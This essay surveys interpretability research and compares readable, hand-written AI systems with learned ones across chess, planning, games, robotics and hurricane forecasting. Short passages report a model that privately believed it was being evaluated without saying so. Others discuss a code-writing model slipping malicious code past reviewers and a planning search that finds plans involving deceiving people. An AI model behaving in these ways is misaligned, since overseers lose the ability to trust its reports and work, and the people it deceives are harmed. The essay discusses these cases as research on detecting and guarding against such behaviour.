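*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers from its parameters and internal numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a very small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which wraps around to 17.

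There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on the test pairs, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the test pairs right too. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

By then the network was using a general method:

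1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents this position by the angle's sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles of the two numbers, here called x and y, using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

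3. For each possible answer c, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up these values over all the circles and favours the answer with the highest total.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The circle for frequency 14 can be divided into 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112. Each number's position is found by multiplying it by 14 and counting around the circle, starting again from 0 after mark 112. This puts 70 at mark 76 and 60 at mark 49. Adding those marks gives 125, which wraps around to mark 12. That is also the position of 17, the remainder when 70 + 60 is divided by 113.

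One circle would not be enough, because 25 sits at mark 11, right beside 17. The table shows how five circles separate the candidates. It weights the circles equally, although the network gives them somewhat different weights.

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
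| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A weighted sum of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (the error that training reduces) fell to about a fifth of its previous value. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. So the 5% that the formula misses did not help the network add, and some of it was probably left over from memorising.

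The explanation is less complete for individual neurons, which each compute one number inside the network. A single frequency accounted for most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons, but for less of the behaviour of the other 79. Even so, few networks have been explained this thoroughly.

A programmer who only wanted a readable replacement for the network would write `(a + b) % 113`, not the recovered algorithm. That line gives the right answers, which a computer can check instantly on all 12,769 pairs, but it does not describe how the network adds. The recovered algorithm does, so it is useful for predicting what the network will do, for instance after someone alters its parameters. For most of the tasks people give to neural networks, no one knows a short program that would do the same job.

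### Multiplication looked messier

Researchers then used the same kind of analysis on networks that multiply modulo a prime number. The networks seemed to use nearly all the possible frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the analysis, which listed the numbers in the order that suits addition.

Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its logarithm. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 is also 5 modulo 7. When the numbers are put in this order, the multiplication network also shows only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into neat groups. A network that looks unreadable may therefore have a simple algorithm that no one has yet found the right notation for.

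Different networks may also do the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which small transformers used only a few frequencies for addition, while another simple type of network used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers. Changing the training settings could also change the mechanism. As its title suggests, the paper looks for a more abstract algorithm that all these networks share. Until someone shows that a particular network uses that algorithm, the only safe way to learn how it adds is to examine it.

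### Turning networks into Python

Taking the addition network apart required a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each item to the next. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

1. It trains networks of various sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test case right.
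2. It simplifies that network's parameters, for example by rounding any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It collects the hidden states that occur, groups them into clusters, and labels each cluster with binary digits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that give the correct next state and output, and puts them into a Python loop.

In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry, as in addition on paper. Whole numbers can be harder to recognise because the network may have stretched and shifted them. If the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5. MIPS can therefore calculate that they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.

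MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from example inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. The comparison with a language model from early 2024 means little now. MIPS's failure on almost half the tasks is more informative, because Michaud and colleagues had already excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

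The computation required also grows quickly, because MIPS labels clusters with binary digits by trying every possible assignment. Two digits give four clusters and 24 assignments, three digits give 40,320, and four give about 21 trillion. A better search could reduce the computation, but a large language model's internal states do not form a few tidy clusters.

### What circuits explain in large models

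In larger networks, researchers look for *circuits*, groups of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Early on, they found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that no neuron has a clear meaning by itself.

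Researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts. It converts the model's internal numbers into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and then approximately rebuilds the original numbers from the list. People or language models name each feature based on when it is active.

Much is lost in the conversion. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimates that replacing the original numbers with the rebuilt ones at one layer of a language model usually makes it as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several such replacements, which may increase the damage. He also warns that the scores researchers usually report make the damage look small.

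In March 2025, Anthropic traced circuits in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers replaced these with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence of an intermediate step that the model never wrote down. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each circuit explained the response to a single prompt without providing a general rule for answering questions.

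The field has grown but is still small. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts it at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. But two of its best-known teams have scaled back the original goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress directly. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the addition network, is listed first on that announcement.

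Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reports that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within 18 months. The team needs to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and trace its causes, and it worries that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve.

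*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of a language model describes a set of internal numbers in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers backed up these findings with other methods.

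Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so they need this kind of confirmation. They also cannot replace a program, because a description such as "the model suspects it is being tested" does not contain a rule for computing what the model will do next.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, does not think the original goal was too ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. He calls this a working hypothesis. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

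According to Cammarata, a neuron's jobs often look unrelated only because people have not seen how they developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes.

Other recent work partly supports him. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a further result from Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. It also points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on the leading companies' private designs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword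 search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip the lossy conversion, which would be a large improvement. But a large language model has more than a million neurons, so even one sentence about each would make a very long dictionary. Researchers would also have to describe how the neurons work together, because a program that replaced the network would need rules as well as a vocabulary, as MYCIN did.

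### Cognitive Emulation

A different doubt about writing the program directly is whether anyone could work out what to write. *A Dialogue on AGI* presents this as a disagreement about the "legibility hypothesis", the claim that people could deduce and reverse-engineer the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome. One character, Gottfried, thinks this is 95% likely. He argues that since one programmer wrote the Python interpreter, the world's AI scientists should be able to work out the small part of the genome that produces intelligence.

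His opponent, Edmund, puts the chance at about 1%. He argues that evolution never favoured algorithms that people would find easy to understand, and that people who can write complex programs cannot necessarily decipher any program of that size. Edmund has the better argument about arbitrary programs, but nobody designed the addition network to be understood either, and it turned out to use school trigonometry.

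In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the London start-up Conjecture proposed building AI that copies how people reason, without first discovering a general theory of intelligence. Such an AI would play chess well, for example, because it thinks about the game as strong human players do. Conjecture wants each component, whether ordinary code or a neural network, to produce what the corresponding step of human thought would produce, without hidden side effects. It does not want to simulate a brain, because the simulation would be as hard to read as the brain.

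Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding how. It expects useful systems to need some Magic, but wants designers to use as little as possible and to keep a record of where it is. It follows the example of the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors except in sections that a programmer has marked "unsafe", so anyone looking for such an error knows where to start.

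The systems should also stay within roughly human ability. Laws and workplace rules are written for people with human limits, and society has long experience of what happens within those limits. As a test, Conjecture suggests that these systems should be able to replace the people in any safety plan that relies on them, without drastically changing how the plan works.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published five months later, is somewhat more concrete. It describes workflows that users can read and edit, built from a library of "AI macros" that each perform a task at human level. Small, specialized models support the macros, and a person stays involved. Conjecture accepts that the result will be less powerful than a superintelligence because it believes nobody can safely build one that is opaque and autonomous.

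Outsiders had little to evaluate. Conjecture said at the start that it would share few technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. That is a coherent reason for secrecy, but as a result, neither text describes a working system in detail or reports a test of one.

Another difficulty is that people cannot explain much of their own thinking. Wei Dai gives the example of a fluent translator who cannot state the rules behind a translation, so emulating the translator would probably require a trained network for the central step. The designer could mark that step as Magic, but the readable part of the system might then be little more than an outline. Conjecture counts much of human intuition as Magic.

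Keeping the system at human-level ability also depends on whoever runs it. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, said in an interview that he expected that changing some settings would easily make such a system superhuman, and that the safety argument would then fail. Conjecture replies that it wants to give careful users a system they can run safely, and that the design was never meant to stop malicious or negligent users. It thinks nobody has such a system for very powerful AI.

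Parts of Conjecture's design are now familiar. DOLORES and Cognitive Core, for instance, also combine a readable sequence of steps with opaque model calls in known places. But they use general-purpose language models for those calls, whereas Conjecture wanted small models with narrow jobs. Neither system has a mechanism for keeping its abilities at a human level.

### Building an AI through code review

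In 2024 Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed letting language models do the programming. In their approach, *constructability*, people do not have to discover the algorithm for intelligence. They only have to understand it as it is being written:

1. Start with a simple AI system in ordinary code.
2. Run it, in a simulation if mistakes would be costly, and find something it does badly.
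3. Have a language model propose a change to the code. Programmers call such a proposal a *pull request*.
4. Have people and other programs review the change and test it, and accept it only if it passes.
5. Repeat this until the system is good enough, then release the reviewed code and keep the language model that wrote it locked away.

Where ordinary code cannot do the job, the system may include small neural networks for narrow tasks.

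Gédéon and Segerie's best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no neural network before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that difference in rating, version 10 should score about 99% against version 1. They also cite Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft that adds to its skills by having a language model write short functions. People can read these functions, and in a constructed system they could delete a skill such as "combat humans" before releasing the system.

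Chess has exact rules, and a program can test a change by playing thousands of games. To try a less well-defined task, Gédéon and Segerie built a prototype that recognises one class of photographs, mostly of daisies. An existing tool cut each picture into segments. One small network learned to recognise petals, and another learned to recognise the discs at the centre of flowers. A third network, built on these two, recognised whole flower heads with 85% accuracy.

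The full constructed system correctly classified 76% of the pictures in a test where half showed the flower, so guessing would give 50%. A similarly small network that learned the whole task at once classified 92% correctly, making a third as many mistakes.

The prototype shows that named parts can be combined into a working recogniser, but with considerably lower accuracy. It is weak evidence for the larger plan, because trained networks still did the recognising and only the way they fitted together was readable. People also had to sort the picture segments by hand, since the language models of the time were too unreliable. Gédéon and Segerie presented the work as a first step and asked for funding to continue.

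### How much code can people read?

Gédéon and Segerie estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would have about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code each, a readable program covering them all would need 100 million lines, which they compare to the size of Apple's Mac operating system.

Writing 100 million lines of code looked like a serious obstacle in 2024, but no longer does. If Anthropic's 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was as long as its first one, writing that many lines at the same speed would take about ten days. Nobody has to read a Lean proof line by line, because the kernel checks it against an exact statement. But a program for recognising daisies has no comparable check, because there is no exact statement of what a daisy looks like.

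A reviewer who reads ten lines a minute and works 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years to read the whole program. A team of 100 would need ten months, which a large company could afford. Understanding how the parts interact is harder. Every entry about Fred and his electric razor made sense to the person who added it to Cyc, and the trouble appeared only when Cyc combined them.

Names may not help much either. A program with five million lines and a million meaningless variable names would be easier to study than a network with 100 million parameters, but perhaps not by enough to matter. Language models can supply better names, but someone still has to check that each name matches what that part of the program does, as Wentworth argued about labels in general.

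Gédéon and Segerie reply that good engineering keeps large programs manageable. Reviewers see one change at a time, and a language model can regularly reorganise the code. Stockfish improved for years without growing. But in their experiment, Anthropic's Claude compiled a list of visual concepts that grew steadily as Claude saw more images, and they only suggest that Claude could probably condense it. They also recommend extensive testing and cite the database program SQLite, which they say has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, 100 million lines of code would need 59 billion lines of tests, which people would have to trust without reading.

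A designer could write only the part of the system that learns and let it acquire its own knowledge of things like daisies and post offices. This has limited benefit, because the code for training and running a neural network is already readable. Nobody can read what the network has learned, and a hand-written learner might likewise fill its memory with entries such as "item 92852384 implies item 8593483 with probability 0.36". Supporters of this approach answer that a designer who understands the learner could force its knowledge into a clearer form, but they have not yet specified that form.

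Reviewers must also consider that the language model may be working against them. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, often through what seems to be an honest mistake. To rule out all such tricks, reviewers would have to rule out nearly all bugs. Strict coding rules can help. For example, a standard from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires almost every loop to have a limit that a program can verify in advance. This makes it possible to check that those loops will end, although Turing proved that no general method can do this for arbitrary machines. Gédéon and Segerie assume for now that the model writing the code is not hiding harmful intentions very deeply, and they think most safety plans assume the same.

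Even readable code with nothing hidden in it can produce harmful results. A person may understand every line of the chess program Stockfish and still not foresee its next move, because the move comes from a search through millions of positions. If a program searches similarly for the best plan to develop a better solar cell, it may find one that involves deceiving people to fund the experiments, even though no line of the code mentions deception. A programmer can limit how far ahead the program searches, but nobody knows which limit would exclude the dangerous plans, and some dangerous plans may be shorter than the harmless ones.

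Gédéon and Segerie consider their case for safety weaker than their case for feasibility, and they regard a fully autonomous general AI as too dangerous even if people can read it. They would instead build many narrow programs, such as one that washes the dishes and another that walks the dog. Each program would be easier to test, but companies with powerful language models would have to keep those models locked away and release only the narrow programs. They admit this arrangement would be very unstable.

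## Comparing explicit systems with learned ones

The flower-recognition prototype did worse than a network that learned the whole task. But the prototype also contained trained networks, so the result isn't a clean comparison between an explicit system and a learned one.

In a fair comparison, both systems get the same inputs. If one gets only the rules of a game and the other also gets to practise, the result partly measures the practice. Both should also get the same amount of computation, or the amounts should at least be stated, because a program that loses after a second on a laptop might win after an hour on a thousand processors. They should be tested on the same range of cases, since a program that plays only chess may be excellent at it and useless for anything else. Old test questions can also favour a learned system, which may have seen them, with the answers, during training.

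Comparing the systems also requires examining their parts. A supposedly explicit system may contain trained networks or numbers that its designers tuned by experiment, and a learned one may depend on a hand-written search program. The comparison should also include the human work spent writing rules, labelling examples or composing prompts. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions, but one from chess comes close.

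### Chess

To choose a move, Stockfish tries out possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It gives the position at the end of each line a score, called an *evaluation*, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Until 2020, it calculated the evaluation with a formula that experts had written from chess concepts, such as the value of each piece. They tuned the formula's numbers by having versions of the program play each other, so even this formula was based partly on game results as well as on what experts knew.

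In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that computes the evaluation from little more than the positions of the pieces. A typical move changes few of these inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network and can run it on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games between versions with and without the network, using the same search and the same time limits. The version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63% of the points.

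Chess players express such results as a difference in Elo rating. A player who is d points ahead should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points on average, so 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93. A second test of 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads, gave 89. The clock made this a fair contest, because the hand-written formula was faster to compute and any time spent on the network was lost to the search.

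Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, from Chess.com, attributes most of that gain to the network. The developers kept the old formula for three more years, though by the end the program used it only in positions that one side had nearly won, where speed mattered more than accuracy. They removed it in July 2023. According to the announcement, reposted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), the removal weakened the program by about 2 Elo points and shortened its code by roughly a quarter.

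Those 2 points measure only what the formula still added in the last small role it had. As a full replacement for the network, it would have been about 250 points weaker, according to a copy of the project's wiki titled *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*. With that gap, the network should score 81% in games against the formula. Stockfish has kept improving since then, and its developers report that version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

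Stockfish is still only partly a learned system. People wrote the code that generates legal moves and searches through them, and on the fastest hardware version 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second, according to Stockfish's release notes. The early networks also learned from scores that searches had produced for millions of positions. Learning therefore replaced only the hand-written rules for judging how good a position is, while the search remained explicit.

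### Planning

A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects. For example, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the cities, and afterwards it is in London. A *classical planner* searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, as GPS did, but with far better methods. People usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL, so a program can check any proposed plan.

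Early language models failed at even simple problems of this kind. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine models with the planner Fast Downward on five kinds of problem and concluded that the models still needed a classical planner to perform consistently.

That conclusion was soon out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. The problems were hard, with up to 477 blocks to stack, compared with at most five in a popular earlier test. Each model received the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and could not use tools. The researchers also made a second version of the problems, replacing all the names, such as "drive" and "truck", with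 random strings so that models could not use the names as clues. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

| System | Type | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
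| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the most recent international planning competition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was compared with strong planners. But its lead depends on the mix of problems. It solved 44 sandwich-making problems to the best planner's 31, but only 16 exploration-rover problems to the best planner's 34. Someone who knew which planner to use for each domain would have solved 253 problems with planners alone.

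The computing resources were also very unequal. Each planner had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes, and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for a plan that works, and note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

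Where Gemini did well, it often seems to have found a method for the whole domain. To rearrange stacks of blocks, it would put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. A programmer could write that method in a few lines, and the program would probably beat every system in the results table at stacking blocks. The classical planners don't include it because their designers wanted programs that work on any problem in PDDL.

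### Games

A language model can write that kind of program itself. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) set two players against each other, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro and given the same rules and five sample games. One player asked Gemini directly for each move. For the other, Gemini turned the rules and sample games into a Python program that lists the legal moves and computes their results. If the program didn't match the sample games, Gemini got the error messages and tried again. An ordinary search program then used the Python code to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

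The player with the written program did at least as well in nine of the ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. But many of its wins are little evidence of better strategy, because the players were not told which moves were legal and an illegal move forfeited the game. The table covers the five games without hidden information, with 200 matches per game.

| Game | Wins for the written program | Wins by forfeit |
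|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses (invented) | 182 | 0 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5 (the rest were draws) | 0 |

The results in Connect Four and the larger version of noughts and crosses are good evidence that search helped. In backgammon, Gemini never finished a game. In gin rummy, Gemini could not write a correct program in 500 attempts, but the faulty program still won because its opponent forfeited nearly every match. The only game the written program lost was Hand of War, an invented card game, where 50 of its 118 losses were forfeits.

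A fairer opponent would be a model that can check whether its moves are legal. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write such checkers for 145 games, and the checkers let through no illegal moves in tests. With a checker, Flash won 56% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. A small piece of explicit code therefore prevented illegal moves in direct play without any search.

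Lou and colleagues then had Flash write programs that play 16 one-player games without using a language model. These programs averaged a score of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, although GPT-5.2 did better in five games, worse in three and tied in eight. The programs had also gone through about 89 rounds of revision per game, with feedback on their scores, while GPT-5.2 had no practice. The finished programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

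A written program can also pass every test and still be wrong in cases that affect the outcome. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tiebreak rule to a small war game. The rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A program without the rule matched the real game on every random test and on at least 98% of the positions reached during search. A player using this program scored 40.4% against an opponent using the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both used the true rules.

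If a rule matters in a share r of random games, the chance that N random test games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. The expected damage is that chance multiplied by the damage from playing without the rule. With r at 2.5%, five sample games miss the rule 88% of the time, and a hundred miss it 8% of the time. More examples did not fix the program, because the language models encoded the rules they had read and did not infer the missing one. Testing on games between good players is more effective. In another game, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a competently played one exposed a fatal error.

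### Robots

In games, the program starts with an exact description of the position. A robot has to work out a description of its surroundings from camera images, and nobody has good written rules for that, or for moving a hand around a cup. Nearly all explicit systems in robotics are therefore hybrids that also use learned components. The competing approach is to use *vision-language-action models*, networks that take in images and an instruction and output movements.

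Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* that such networks can carry out short skills but become unreliable in long procedures, such as clearing a workspace or handling surgical instruments. They add a written graph of the order in which actions must happen and a memory of the steps already done. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a similar division, in which a plan gives a learned controller one primitive step at a time.

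*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. In its system, a model that can interpret images explores the scene and records the starting state, and a search program then plans with PDDL actions. With this setup, models with 4 to 27 billion parameters substantially outperformed larger ones that chose actions directly from images, while generating less text and looking at fewer images. Much of the gain comes from the preconditions written into the PDDL actions. They keep the search from considering impossible actions, such as pouring from a closed bottle, whereas a model that acts directly has to work out what is possible at every step.

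This is good evidence for tasks with a known list of actions. It doesn't show what happens when a robot in a kitchen needs an action that nobody listed. Even a perfect planner would produce a flawed plan from a wrong description of the starting situation.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a hard test for learned systems because they are compared with explicit systems that have excellent rules. Physics-based models solve the equations that govern the motion of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's hurricane model instead learned patterns from past weather. It still relies on physics indirectly, since learned weather models usually train on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model.

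The US National Hurricane Center checks all forecasts after each season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares only what forecasters could have used at the time. For example, the main American model finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the report scores the model's previous run, shifted to fit the storm's current position.

In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. The European physics-based model ranked in the middle over that period but was close to DeepMind's at four and five days. The American physics-based model was among the weakest. Beating the official forecasts is impressive because the forecasters see all the models, including DeepMind's, before they decide. For the same reason, the result isn't a direct comparison of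 learning with physics.

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10, reports that by 6 September DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones across the Atlantic and much of the Pacific. Those figures leave out the European model, which was the best physics-based model the year before. For storm strength, DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official forecast, and a weighted combination of several models did best.

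Then Hurricane Isaias hit Florida on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis that compared groups of forecasts from each model. DeepMind's model did best, followed by the learned European and American models. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based models put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so the stronger evidence is that DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans by mid-October, for the second year running.

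Learning alone did not guarantee good forecasts. The learned European model predicted tracks well in 2025 but predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. The predictions of DeepMind's model also tend to jump from one forecast to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the model had a lower average error than the official forecast, but a former branch chief at the hurricane center thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Because people plan evacuations around published forecasts, forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy for steadiness, which average error does not measure.

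### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in machines, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. He wrote that this helps at first, but progress stalls, and general methods that can use ever more computation overtake these programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

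Supporters of readable programs reply that the lesson favours computation and search, not neural networks as such. Sutton's essay partly supports this view, because he names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching, with an evaluation function that people had designed. The chess engine Stockfish still uses explicit search.

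However, the reply establishes less than its supporters need. Stockfish still uses search but no longer uses the experts' knowledge of chess, and a readable program for recognising flowers or running a household would consist mostly of that kind of knowledge. The hurricane results also count against the reply, because a learned model overtook physics-based models that use enormous amounts of computation and have no trained network at their core.

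Programs written by language models may change the argument more. Sutton objected to knowledge that people put in by hand, which is slow to write and does not grow with computing power. Lou and colleagues' game programs are explicit, but all 89 rounds of revision were automated. If the approach spreads, readable programs could improve with cheaper computing much as neural networks do. So far it works best in games, where every revision gets a score within seconds.

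### A claimed limit on statistical learning

Wu (2026), in *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, argues that merely adding data, parameters and computation will not make learned systems capable of strict deduction. Wu holds that deduction requires a system to do four things: pick out the parts of a statement, keep their meaning fixed from step to step, preserve the relations between them, and distinguish "all dogs are mammals" from "all mammals are dogs". Rough versions of these abilities are enough for generalising from examples, but deduction needs all four in full.

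Wu argues that an inference is either valid or not, so a system that gets 95% of steps right is only simulating deduction, and its mistakes add up over a long argument. Wu also predicts that such a system's accuracy will depend on the subject matter even when the logic is the same, that its accuracy will fall as arguments get longer, and that it will accept plausible fallacies. Studies of earlier language models found all three.

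The planning results test the first two predictions, because a plan fails if even one action breaks a condition. With random names, GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer than it had before, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. The effect Wu describes is real, but it is smaller in each stronger model. Gemini sometimes identified a familiar domain despite the random names, which may have helped it. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

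The models' plans were also far too long for a system that gets each step right 95% of the time. Such a system would complete a 200-step plan less than once in 25,000 attempts. Several models produced valid plans longer than that without any tools, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729 steps. Machine-checked proofs with millions of lines also suggest that models can be more reliable than this, but they are weaker evidence of what a model can do alone because the proof checker could reject mistakes along the way.

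Wu's answer to such cases is that a system has undergone "structural reorganization" and crossed the boundary if training of any kind gives it the four properties. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's leap to training aimed at reasoning, and Wu could count that as more than scaling. But then any result would fit the claim, since a success would show that the system had reorganised and a failure would show that it hadn't. To test the claim, someone would have to find the four properties inside a network without looking at how well it reasons.

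The argument has already fared poorly as a forecast that learned systems will keep failing at long, exact reasoning. Wu's point about guarantees is stronger. A learned system with an excellent record can still produce an invalid plan, which is why Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate checker.

### What predicts the winner

It helps to choose between explicit and learned systems separately for each part of a task. Explicit code is the better choice for a part if its rules are exact and a computer can apply them with little computation. Examples include the legal moves in chess, the conditions for a robot's actions, and the Towers of Hanoi, which an ordinary program solves immediately and MAKER solved with millions of model calls.

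Exact rules are not enough if applying them takes too much computation. Physicists know the equations of the atmosphere, but a computer can solve them only on a grid and must approximate anything smaller than the grid's cells. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains that global physics-based models miss the fine detail that determines a hurricane's strength, and that they made the least skilful forecasts of strength in 2025. A learned model can pick up regularities in past weather without computing all that detail.

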